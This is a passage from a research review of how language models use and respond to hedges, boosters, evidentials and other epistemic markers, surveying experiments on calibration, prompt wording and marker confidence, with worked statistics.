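Experts used about five genuine markers for every performed one, yet their ratio is far below 1. The 1 added to p to prevent division by zero is so much larger than p that the ratio mostly reflects g. The ranking also depends on the formula. The models do better than the non-expert writers on the published ratio, but they come last when we calculate the genuine share from the group averages. Similarly, genuine markers have almost no effect on the divergence measure, because its denominator varies only between about 1.18 and 1.28 across the groups. The counts in the first two rows are more informative than either measure.

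These counts are only as accurate as the division between genuine and performed markers. The annotator, here a language model, reads one sentence at a time and decides whether each type of marker is present. Suppose an essay says "It depends on how one defines causation," one of Bakhshi's examples of a gesture, and the next sentence gives two definitions and explains what follows from each. The first sentence then introduces a real distinction, but an annotator judging it alone would call it performed.

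The opposite error, counting markers as genuine when they aren't, is worse. Bakhshi's scheme defines "may" and "probably" as genuine, so it would count all 134 uses of "may" in Shalevska's ChatGPT essays, which look more like a habit than 134 separate judgements. It would also count "according to the city archive" as genuine, even if the model had invented the archive's record. Pham found that evidentials were common in both sets of linguistics articles but that ChatGPT's citations were often inaccurate or fictitious, and under Bakhshi's scheme the fictitious ones would raise the genuine count.

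Refining the wording test cannot fix this. A model that always answers 1931 and one that keeps changing the year can both write "It probably opened in 1931", so anyone coding the sentence from the text alone must give it the same label both times. As with "about" and "may", a researcher needs repeated answers to find out whether the hedge goes with doubt. Bakhshi partly accepts this, describing the scheme as a measure of surface markers and leaving the underlying states to close reading, but a close reader also has only the text.

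The scheme can detect vagueness. "This is a complex question" gives a reader nothing to act on, while "the two documents disagree about the year" identifies something to check. Labels such as "specific" and "vague" would describe this difference without implying that the annotator knows whether the hesitation is sincere.

Some functions can be seen in a text if there is enough of it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked at reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. They had another model mark the traces that seriously tested their own conclusions, for example by building the best case for the other side. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, hedged most often, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words, but only 14% of its traces contained a serious test, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The marking matched human judgements of how serious a test was only 79% of the time,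 but the gap is large enough to show that frequent hedging is a poor sign of careful checking.

### Formulas that the lists miss

Lists based on human academic prose also leave out phrases that models use a great deal. The evidence on how often models use them is uneven:

- **"Deeply nuanced", "admits no easy answers".** Bakhshi found an average of 7.33 complexity tokens in each model essay, 4.63 in each expert essay and 4.77 in those by the other human writers. None of the four word lists contains these phrases.
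- **"It depends on how one defines…", "From a certain perspective".** Bakhshi's averages imply roughly four or five such gestures per model essay and about one per human essay. A search with Jiang and Hyland's list would find "certain" in the second phrase and could count it as a booster.
- **"Remains an open question".** The models left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for experts and 8% for other writers. The prompt's instruction about uncertainty may explain part of this.
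- **"Your reaction is understandable".** Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found "understandable" and similar words frequently in the models' moral explanations. The phrase sounds gentle, but it is an assertion.
- **"Based on my training data", "As of my last update".** These are specific to chatbots, so a list drawn from human essays has no reason to include them. None of these studies counts them.

Adding such phrases to a list would help, but the list might soon go out of date. Kosch and colleagues describe research on "delve", "underscore" and "intricate", words that became much more common in academic writing after ChatGPT's release. Several declined sharply in early 2024, once people recognized them as signs of a chatbot. In the conference papers, such words peaked around 2024 and then faded. Writers may have edited them out, or newer models may have stopped producing them. Hedging formulas could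 also become less common, and a researcher using an old list would then report that models had become less cautious when only their phrasing had changed.

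## Experiments that put markers into prompts: do models treat the categories as different?

To test whether markers such as "perhaps" and "certainly" make a difference to a model, researchers keep the question the same, change only the marker in the prompt, and compare the answers. Counting markers in finished essays can't show this. Suppose a model normally says that a bridge opened in 1931. One user tells it "The bridge opened in 1934" and another tells it "The bridge might have opened in 1934." If the model accepts 1934 less often after the second statement, it responds differently to hedged and plain claims.

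How a model should respond to a marker depends on what the marker is attached to. When a user hedges a claim, the model has reason to rely on that claim less. But in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", the marker only introduces the answer. The correct answer is Paris whichever marker is used, so ideally the model's answer wouldn't change.

A model that reacts to a marker in a prompt may still use it badly in its own answers. For example, it could give less weight to a user's claim that contains "perhaps" but add "perhaps" to its own claims at random. Two phrases may also produce different results for reasons unrelated to their categories, so an experiment needs several phrases from each category.

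### Markers that introduce an answer

For *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Zhou and colleagues wrote 50 openings for an answer (31 weakeners, 18 strengtheners and a bare "It's") and had models finish the sentence. They also labelled each opening for plausibility shields, evidentials, factive verbs, named sources and first-person pronouns. "Wikipedia confirms it's", for example, is a strengthener with an evidential, a factive verb and a source. They left out approximators because trivia questions have discrete answers, so "about Paris" makes no sense.

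The questions came from three trivia and search collections (200 from each) and a set of 53 about capital cities. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared within the next ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With GPT-3, weakeners led to 47% correct answers on average and strengtheners to 40%. Evidentials improved accuracy in three of the four sets, and factive verbs lowered it consistently. The researchers also tested five other OpenAI models, including GPT-4:

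| Average accuracy | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges | 46.8% | 82.2% |
| Boosters | 39.2% | 79.3% |
| Without a factive verb | 46.8% | 82.1% |
| With a factive verb | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| With an evidential | 44.9% | 82.0% |
| Without an evidential | 43.3% | 79.9% |

GPT-4 shows the same pattern with smaller gaps for hedges and factive verbs. Both models are old now, so the experiment is mainly useful for its method and the problems encountered in running it.

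One problem is that the strengtheners are mostly factive. Zhou and colleagues label 11 of the 18 as factive and attribute the gap between weakeners and strengtheners to this. They apply the label loosely, since it covers "It must be" and "The rules state it's", although neither "must" nor "state" presupposes that the answer is true. "It must be" was the best opening on the Jeopardy questions, with 39% correct. The worst result they report is for "We realize it's", which gave 14% on the capital cities, where many openings gave 100%. GPT-3 may have continued it with something like "a difficult question" and never named a city. If so, the result reflects how people use that phrase and is weak evidence about factive verbs in general.

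Evidentials mostly helped only in comparison with other markers. On one trivia set, "Online says it's" gave 66% correct, compared with 62.5% for a plain prompt with no opening. No other opening beat the plain prompt on that set, and none did on the Jeopardy questions. GPT-3 had not looked anything up, so the attributions were false and "Wikipedia says" can't have supplied evidence. The phrase may have made the model more likely to continue as an encyclopedia would.

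Numerical markers worked no better than verbal ones. Prompts with "I'm 90% sure it's" led to a correct answer 57% of the time on the same trivia set. Accuracy usually peaked at stated confidence levels between 70% and 90% and fell at 100%.

### Can the training text explain this?

To look for an explanation, Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public collection of training text. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites. Phrases of certainty occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers, while phrases of uncertainty occurred 222 times in questions and 436 in answers. People with a problem write "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who can solve it write "I think you meant to write…" out of politeness rather than doubt. A model trained on such text might learn that correct answers tend to follow hedges.

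The certainty part of this explanation depends on one phrase, "I know", which accounts for 245 of the 280 occurrences of certainty phrases in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers. Without it, phrases of certainty are equally common in both, at about 34 or 35 per million words, and "it must be" is nearly twice as common in answers as in questions. The pattern for uncertainty remains even without its most frequent phrase, "I think", as the other phrases occur about 60 times in questions and 134 times in answers. The counts therefore plausibly explain why hedges helped, but do little to explain why boosters hurt.

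The explanation for the drop at 100% is better. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" in these posts, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

GPT-3 was also a little less sure after weakeners such as "maybe" than after strengtheners, as the words' ordinary meaning suggests, even though it was right more often. After a weakener, it spread its probability slightly more evenly over the alternatives to its top answer. In three of the four sets, it also gave its correct answers slightly lower probability than after a strengthener (53% against 55% in one set).

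### Markers on what a user claims

A marker in a user's claim can reasonably affect a model's answer, whereas one in a trivia question should not. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "London is the capital of France", and worded the falsehood in 19 ways. After each version, they asked the model whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. They counted the model as following the user only if it answered yes for London and no for Paris. They used only facts that the model got right when nobody contradicted them.

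Their measure is the context-following rate:

context-following rate = answers that follow the user ÷ (answers that follow the user + answers that keep the original fact)

If a model follows the user on 300 facts, keeps the original on 100 and gives inconsistent answers on 50, its rate is 300 ÷ 400, or 75% (invented figures). Du and colleagues ranked the 19 wordings by this rate for each of 16 open models and tested whether a wording's average rank differed from chance. These are the wordings closest to the linguistic categories:

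| Wording | Example | Rank among the 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook…" | higher than chance |
| Strong stance | "is definitely London" | no reliable difference |
| Hearsay | "I've heard that…" | no reliable difference |
| Weak stance | "might be London" | lower than chance |
| Belief report | "My brother believes…" | lower than chance |

The models thus resisted a falsehood more when it was hedged than in most other wordings, but adding "definitely" didn't reliably make them accept it. A plain statement is already a full assertion, so a booster has little to add. However, the test compares "definitely" only with the average of all the wordings, not with the plain statement.

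The gap between authority and belief reports is harder to interpret because both the source and the phrasing change. The prompts pair "according to" with bodies such as the United Nations, and "believes" with people such as "my dentist". Testing "according to my dentist" would show which of the two changes matters.

Some wordings that have no bearing on the evidence also raised the rate. Models followed "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" and "Remember that London is the capital of France" more often than chance. They also followed "Suppose London is the capital of France", but a model that answers yes after "suppose" may only be answering within the supposition, so a high rate doesn't always mean that the model treats the claim as true.

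Du and colleagues tested models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the user less overall. In the Gemma family and the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the differences between groups of wordings seemed to grow with model size, so larger models may be more sensitive to how a user phrases a claim.

Models can also have trouble with "I believe" when the user says it. Someone who writes "I believe the bridge opened in 1934" has that belief even if the date is wrong, so a model asked whether the user believes it should say yes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of tests for belief, knowledge and fact. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's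 accuracy at acknowledging first-person beliefs fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the beliefs were false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* reports that the most recent models in the study were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, so ignorance of the facts can't explain these failures. The models may have corrected the claim when they were asked about the person's belief.

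In the 2024 version, *Belief in the Machine*, the models also scored higher on third-person belief tasks (80.7%) than on first-person ones (54.4%). Urmson's account suggests a reason. "I believe" usually qualifies the claim that follows, so a listener would normally respond to the claim, while "James believes" is more clearly a report about James. A model that has learned the usual response to "I believe" may give it even when the question is explicitly about the belief. In that case, the model would be misapplying a normally reasonable response rather than failing to notice the verb.

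Models should treat "know" differently, because nobody can know a falsehood. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a robust grasp of this. Their conclusion and the mixed results for factive openings in GPT-3 give little support to the idea that models reliably treat factive verbs as a category.

### Markers on evidence

An evidential usually matters because it affects how much information should change our minds. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this with everyday scenes. If the ground is wet and people are holding umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang asked models for a probability before and after such news, and introduced the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

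With "you learned", the probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average, depending on the model and how Jhang ran it. With "someone said", they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 set-ups, and the other two showed no reliable difference. GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities moved 25.3 points with "you learned" and 5.4 points less with "someone said", so hearsay had roughly four-fifths the effect of learned information.

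The average hides a split between news that supports a conclusion and news that counts against it:

| Mean change in probability (points) | Support, "learned" | Support, "someone said" | Opposition, "learned" | Opposition, "someone said" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
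| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

The three commercial models discounted hearsay mostly when it counted against the conclusion. That could be sensible, since a rumour that conflicts with the scene is a little less believable than one that fits it. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, did the opposite. Jhang noticed this split only after seeing the results and didn't test it, but it suggests that the models don't share a rule for hearsay.

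"Someone said" also increased the share of probabilities that moved the wrong way, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2-7B. Some of these cases may be errors in the materials, since only 17 of the 20 sentences Jhang checked matched their labels. But such errors can't explain the increase, because both versions used the same sentences.

There is no version without a marker for comparison, and "learned" suggests that the news is true. The smaller movement with "someone said" could therefore arise because models give extra weight to "learned", less weight to "someone said", or both. We also don't know how much less weight "someone said" should get, because no people gave probabilities for these scenes.

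Scientific papers contain hedges and boosters in nearly every argument, and models increasingly help to review them. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of 504 conference submissions. It was told to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six other models then reviewed both versions, and all six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. The preference was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and lower for 6%. It would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers, and only the cautious version of 2.8%.

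It would be easy to conclude that boosters impress model reviewers, but the rewrites differed mainly in their hedges:

| Per 1,000 words | Original papers | Confident rewrites | Cautious rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges | 1.5 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Boosters | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

To separate the two effects, the researchers tested three of the reviewers on texts in which only the hedges or only the boosters had changed. Adding hedges to the confident rewrites lowered all three reviewers' scores. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was reliable only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to the cautious rewrites didn't necessarily raise the scores. Hedges had a clearer effect than boosters, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

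A reviewer is wrong to mark down a paper for hedges that only change its tone, but a hedge can also weaken the claim. One of the study's examples describes a method that changes a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content", and the cautious rewrite replaces this with "while seeking to preserve" the content. A method described this way may fail to preserve the content, so a lower score could be partly fair. Even so, a preference this strong is worrying in a field where, as Hyland found, careful writers hedge well-supported results out of accuracy and courtesy. Rewriting in general doesn't explain the penalty, because versions that imitated native and non-native English received nearly the same scores. The penalty resembles the reward models' bias against "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

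### Do people respond in the same way?

Most of these experiments had no human participants. The Turkish experiment by Karakaş and Şimşek did, but the people and models in it supplied the evidential ending instead of responding to one. People used *-DI* 15.9 percentage points more often after a trustworthy source. The models were given three versions of the task. Google's Gemma-3-27B shifted in the same direction as people in all three, by 9.6 points when it filled the gap freely, 13.4 when the prompt asked for the past tense and 12.6 when it chose between two ready-made forms.

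The other models were less consistent. Orbita shifted by 14.0 points in the wrong direction in the free version. It shifted by 18.1 points in the right direction when the prompt asked for the past tense, but that figure comes from too few answers to be reliable. When the models chose between two forms, no shift remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The answer format mattered at least as much as the source. After trustworthy sources, Gemma-3-27B used *-DI* about 98% of the time when it wrote the word itself and 79% when it picked from two options.

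For hedges and boosters, the comparison with people is indirect. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on plain openings about as often as on openings with strengtheners. The models' weak response to "definitely" and greater resistance to "might" fit that pattern. It is reasonable to say that models respond to hedges and to a source's standing in roughly the direction a human listener would. But because the same models also give way to "Okay sweetie", there is much less reason to think they respond for the same reasons as a listener.

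These experiments do not test the distinction between approximators and shields. A simple test would give a model either "The bridge is about 270 metres long" or "I think the bridge is 270 metres long", then ask whether that statement would be true of a bridge measuring 268 metres. A model that follows the linguistic distinction should answer yes for "about" and no for "I think".

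## Do markers track correct answers?

A marker helps a reader spot a model's errors only if answers with that marker are right more often, or less often, than other answers. To check this, researchers ask a model many questions whose correct answers are known, note which markers each answer contains, and compare how often answers with and without each marker are right. The comparison doesn't use the model's internal confidence.

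### Strengtheners and weakeners in 2023

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models available in 2023. They combined each question with 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express its certainty, and collected 125,244 answers. They read samples of these answers and listed 76 strengtheners, such as "I am confident", and 105 weakeners, such as "I'm not sure".

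Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The markers therefore tracked correct answers to some extent, but nearly half of the answers with a strengthener were wrong.

Readers could use odds to see how much they can learn from each kind of marker. The odds of a correct answer are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, so their odds were 0.53 ÷ 0.47 = 1.13. Answers with a weakener were right 32% of the time. On average, 20% of the answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener, so answers with either kind of marker were right (0.20 × 0.53 + 0.14 × 0.32) ÷ 0.34 = 44% of the time.

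| Answers with | Share of all answers | Correct | Odds of being correct | Odds compared with the bottom row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a strengthener | 20% | 53% | 1.13 | × 1.4 |
| a weakener | 14% | 32% | 0.47 | × 0.6 |
| either | 34% | 44% | 0.80 | 1 |

Among answers that contain either a strengthener or a weakener, the odds of being correct are about 1.4 times the overall odds for answers with a strengthener and about 0.6 times for answers with a weakener. These figures are averages over very different models and prompts, so they illustrate the size of the effect and don't describe any particular model.

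The published figures also allow a rough estimate of accuracy for the remaining answers, which were plain statements or contained a phrase between the two kinds. Zhou and colleagues report that 17% of all wrong answers contained a strengthener. Wrong answers with a strengthener made up about 9.4% of all answers (0.20 × 0.47), so about 55% of all answers must have been wrong. That leaves an accuracy of about 45% for the answers with neither a strengthener nor a weakener. People in the same study relied on plain openings about as often as on strengtheners, although these figures don't justify doing so.

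The gap between 53% and 32% is hard to interpret, partly because 16 of the 49 prompts included an instruction to lean towards certainty (eight prompts) or doubt (eight). Markers in those answers partly reflect the instruction, which would weaken any link between markers and correct answers.

Pooling the models could instead make markers appear to track correct answers better than they do. The smaller LLaMA-2 and Claude models wrote more weakeners than strengtheners, unlike most of the others, and smaller models generally make more mistakes. Suppose one model always adds "I'm confident" and is right 70% of the time, while another always adds "I'm not sure" and is right 30% of the time. The pooled results would show a 40-point gap in accuracy between the two markers, even though neither model's marker separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

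Some weakeners may also come from replies that never chose an option. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" was the second most common weakener, with 1,931 uses. A reply that stops there can't be right, and readers already know not to rely on it.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

People usually ask a chatbot a question without asking how sure it is, so Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied hedges that models add unprompted. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question both in full and with a key detail removed. For example, removing Geronimo's name from one question left "Of which tribe was this chief?"

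Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. The gap is about as wide as the one between weakeners and strengtheners in 2023, so a hedge from a newer model is still a reason to check an answer. But the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the errors had no hedge. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

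Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (the AUROC). The internal confidence of older models scored 75 to 78%. The wording of these answers, tested on different questions, scores only 56%, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

The incomplete questions, which made up half of the prompts, don't seem to distort these results. The published rates imply that about 64% of hedged answers and 35% of unhedged answers to the complete questions were wrong.

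The incomplete questions are informative because we know what the model was missing. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. A model that answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" has to guess which chief the user means. Yet the models hedged their wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often than their wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing detail or said whom they took the question to be about in only 27 of 471 answers.

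The coding of hedges is the weakest part of this study. Sadi and colleagues sorted answers into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") and assertive ("definitely"). They put plain statements in the qualified level, so an answer with "likely" counts as unhedged, though most linguists would call the word a hedge. The two coders agreed poorly at first, then reread the definitions, scored the answers again and agreed on every one. This suggests that the boundary between levels depends on a convention they had to settle. The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have led them to drop hedges.

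### How often "fairly certain" is right

Categories such as "weakener" and "hedged" treat dozens of phrases as equivalent. A model might use "fairly certain" carefully and "possibly" at random, and a pooled figure would hide this. Jiayu Liu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured each marker separately. For a marker W, a set of questions D and a model M, they define marker confidence as

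Conf(W, D, M) = correct answers containing W ÷ all answers containing W

Like Liu and Cohan's average of internal confidence, this figure doesn't depend on what people take the word to mean.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, on seven datasets of questions with known answers. The datasets covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, medicine and law. They prompted each model to give its answer and then exactly one marker. Some replies still had none, and the researchers treated "no marker" as a marker of its own.

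They worked out each marker's confidence on one part of a dataset and then used it to predict how often answers with that marker would be right elsewhere. To score the predictions, they used expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with the same or similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new answers contain "fairly certain", which has a marker confidence of 80%, and 70% of them are right. The other 400 contain "possibly", which has a marker confidence of 50%, and 55% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. It would be 0 if confidence matched accuracy in every group.

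For comparison, the researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table shows the average for all seven models and individual results for three. The last column is explained below.

| | Error of markers, same dataset | Error of markers, different dataset | Error of stated numbers | Rank correlation of markers between datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
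| Average of seven models | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 | 0.11 |

The comparison on new questions from the same dataset gave markers an unfair advantage over numbers. The researchers set each marker's confidence level using answers they had already graded, but took the stated numbers at face value. They could have adjusted the numbers in the same way. If answers marked "90" turn out to be right 70% of the time, "90" can be read as 70%. With this advantage, markers appeared to beat numbers by a wide margin, though GPT-4o's markers still did slightly worse than its numbers. When the researchers applied the markers' confidence levels to a different dataset, six of the seven models did worse with markers than with raw numbers.

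A low error within one dataset doesn't show that the markers are informative. A model that chose its markers at random would also have an error close to zero, because the answers with each marker would be correct about as often as the model's answers overall.

Marker confidence varies from one marker to another, but not by much. Among markers that a model used at least 50 times in a dataset, the standard deviation of marker confidence was on average about 14% of the mean. For a model whose markers average 70%, that is a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

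The accuracy of a single marker varied more than this across datasets, with a standard deviation of about 24% of the mean, or 17 points for a marker that averages 70%. The variation was larger across datasets for each of the seven models. Knowing which dataset a question came from would help more in predicting whether the answer was right than knowing which marker the model had used.

### Why the meaning shifts with the subject

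For a typical marker, the correlation between its accuracy on a dataset and the model's overall accuracy there was 0.76. In other words, when a dataset was hard for the model, the answers it marked "fairly certain" were wrong more often too. Suppose the figures for one model look like this (they are invented):

| | All answers correct | "Fairly certain" answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 90% | 92% |
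| Law | 55% | 60% |

Someone who uses the model for mathematics will learn that its "fairly certain" answers are almost always right. If they then get a "fairly certain" answer to a legal question, they will trust it far too much. The marker adds only a few points to what the reader could have guessed from the model's record in each subject.

A model with reliable markers would write "fairly certain" less often in a harder subject, such as law, than in an easier one, such as mathematics, but about 90% of the answers it marked this way would be right in both. The correlation between a subject's difficulty and the accuracy of these answers would therefore be near zero.

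Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. If a model attaches "fairly certain" to most of its answers, the accuracy of those answers must be close to its overall accuracy. This is little evidence that the phrase tracks correctness, since a phrase that appears on most answers can't do much to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The question format also affects how often a marker accompanies a correct answer. Three of the seven datasets had yes/no questions, and the others offered four or five options. A model that knows nothing and writes "possibly" will be right about 50% of the time on the yes/no questions and 20 to 25% of the time on the others. One of the study's criticisms therefore seems too harsh. The researchers expected a good model to have some markers with a confidence near 0%, but found a marker under 10% in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset.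 A model that picks an option should rarely do worse than a guess, so it would be strange to want markers that low, and an answer such as "I don't know" would serve the reader better.

Chance levels and hard subjects could shift every marker up or down together and leave their order intact. A reader could then still rely on "certain" more than on "possibly", whatever the subject. The researchers tested this with a rank correlation (Spearman's), which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n markers, and d as the difference between a marker's two ranks,

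rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with four markers, ranked by how often the answers containing them were right:

| Marker | Rank in medicine | Rank in law | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "certain" | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| "fairly certain" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "probably" | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| "possibly" | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 8 ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.2, close to the average of 0.21 that the researchers found. With a correlation this low, the most reliable marker in one subject can easily be among the less reliable in another.

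Rare markers make any ranking noisy, since the measured accuracy of a marker that appears only ten times could differ greatly from its true accuracy by chance. But the average rank correlation stayed at 0.21 when the researchers kept only markers with at least 100 uses, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the low correlation. Even within mathematics, the ranking changed with difficulty. The rank correlation between an easier and a harder set of problems was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral-7B, which is low but higher than the same models' averages across subjects (0.12 and 0.11).

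More accurate models tended to have more stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and stability. This is encouraging, but it rests on seven models, all now old. Current models may do considerably better.

Models can order probability words sensibly in someone else's text and still use them in their own answers in a way that doesn't follow that order. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models reading these words put them in much the same order as people do, although the probabilities they attach are distorted. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama 4 model judged statements with "almost certain" more likely to be true than statements with "unlikely".

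### When the setting changes

Subject matter isn't the only thing that shifts the link between markers and right answers. In the role-play experiment by Ulmer and colleagues, it also shifted with the role that the model was playing. To see how well strengtheners and weakeners matched the answers, the researchers used a statistic called Yule's Y. It starts from the odds of a correct answer with a strengthener, divided by the odds with a weakener. If r is the square root of that ratio,

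Y = (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1)

Y is 0 when answers with strengtheners and answers with weakeners are right equally often, positive when those with strengtheners are right more often, and negative when they are right less often. For the averages from 2023, the ratio is 1.13 ÷ 0.47 = 2.4, r is about 1.55 and Y is about 0.2, which is a weak link in the right direction.

Ulmer and colleagues found that how well markers tracked correct answers varied across models and roles, ranging from perfectly to completely in reverse. In the reversed cases, a reader would have done better to trust the hedged answers than the confident ones.

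Values of 1 and −1 need care, because Y reaches one of them as soon as one of the four counts is zero. Suppose a model uses 80 strengtheners, half of them on wrong answers, and only three weakeners, all on wrong answers. Y is then 1, the score for perfect use, because no answer with a weakener is right, even though the strengtheners don't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Models that seldom use one kind of marker will produce such values by chance.

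The same models then answered 100 questions from each of several subject areas, with the role unchanged. Within a single model, the match between markers and correct answers again varied drastically by subject. This result, from newer commercial models, agrees with the results on marker confidence. Stated percentages were also unreliable in the role-plays, where their calibration error reached 44 points.

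### "I know", "according to" and "about"

Nearly all of this evidence compares words of confidence with words of doubt, and it provides much less information about finer linguistic categories. The twenty most common strengtheners that Zhou and colleagues found include "I know" (2,661 uses), the only first-person factive verb on the list, and "I am certain" (3,833 uses). It would be useful to know whether answers with "I know" were right more often than answers with "I am certain", but the list gives only the number of uses. Neither this list nor the matching list of weakeners contains "I think", "probably" or "perhaps", the hedges people would think of first.

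The evidential verb "seem" appears among the weakeners in "seems unlikely" (1,192 uses). When answering a multiple-choice question, a model probably writes this about an option it is rejecting. "Option C seems unlikely" may be part of a confident argument for option A, but a program that searches for weakeners would count it as doubt about the answer.

Neither list includes source attributions. The models were prompted for certainty, not sources, and a multiple-choice exam rarely calls for a phrase like "according to the city archive". These experiments don't test whether answers that name a source are more often right.

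Approximators are missing too, because most of the questions don't have answers that can be rounded. The nearest evidence is the research on human speakers that Ulmer and colleagues review. It shows that people can call 52 "50" without misleading anyone, but that calling 50 "52" suggests a precision that isn't there. People also use round numbers to commit themselves to less when they don't know the exact one.

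A model could do something similar by giving a coarser answer when it lacks a precise one. Suppose someone asks it twenty times what year a bridge opened, and it answers 1931 nine times, 1933 six times and 1938 five times. No year has a majority, but every answer falls in the same decade. "It opened in the 1930s" would be a better answer than "It probably opened in 1931", because it is consistent with all twenty answers and needs no hedge.

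Coarser answers are easier to get right, so comparing their accuracy directly with that of exact answers is unfair. "In the 1930s" is true for any of ten years, so it will be right more often than "in 1931" even if the model chooses between the two forms at random. Comparing the accuracy of answers with and without "about" would have the same flaw. A fairer test would let the model answer freely, then ask it for an exact figure every time and grade only the exact figures. If the exact figures were right for 80% of the questions the model had first answered exactly and for 30% of those where it had written "about", then "about" would be a sign of missing knowledge. If both rates were 80%, the model would only have been rounding.

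## Do markers track the model's internal confidence?

A model's use of "probably" may match its internal confidence even when the word is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In that case, the confidence is miscalibrated but the wording reflects it accurately. Researchers test for this by comparing the wording with an estimate of the model's internal confidence.

### Asking the same question twenty times

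The usual method looks for conflicts between a model's answer and the other answers it could have given:

1. The researcher asks when the bridge opened and takes a sentence from the answer, such as "It probably opened in 1931."
2. The researcher asks the same question 20 more times, each time in a new conversation. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so the answers can differ.
3. A second model, acting as a judge, compares the sentence with each new answer and decides whether they conflict.
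4. The internal confidence is 1 minus the share of new answers that conflict with the sentence.

When the judge can't decide, Liu and Cohan count half a contradiction. Suppose 13 of the new answers give 1931, four give 1934, and three say only that the bridge is very old. The internal confidence is then

1 − (4 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.725

A single estimate like this is rough. If a model would answer 1931 in 70% of a very long run, it can easily give that answer in 60% or 80% of a batch of 20. Averages over hundreds of sentences are much steadier. The judge makes few mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Liu and Cohan used as the judge, matched human annotators on 98% of 300 examples.

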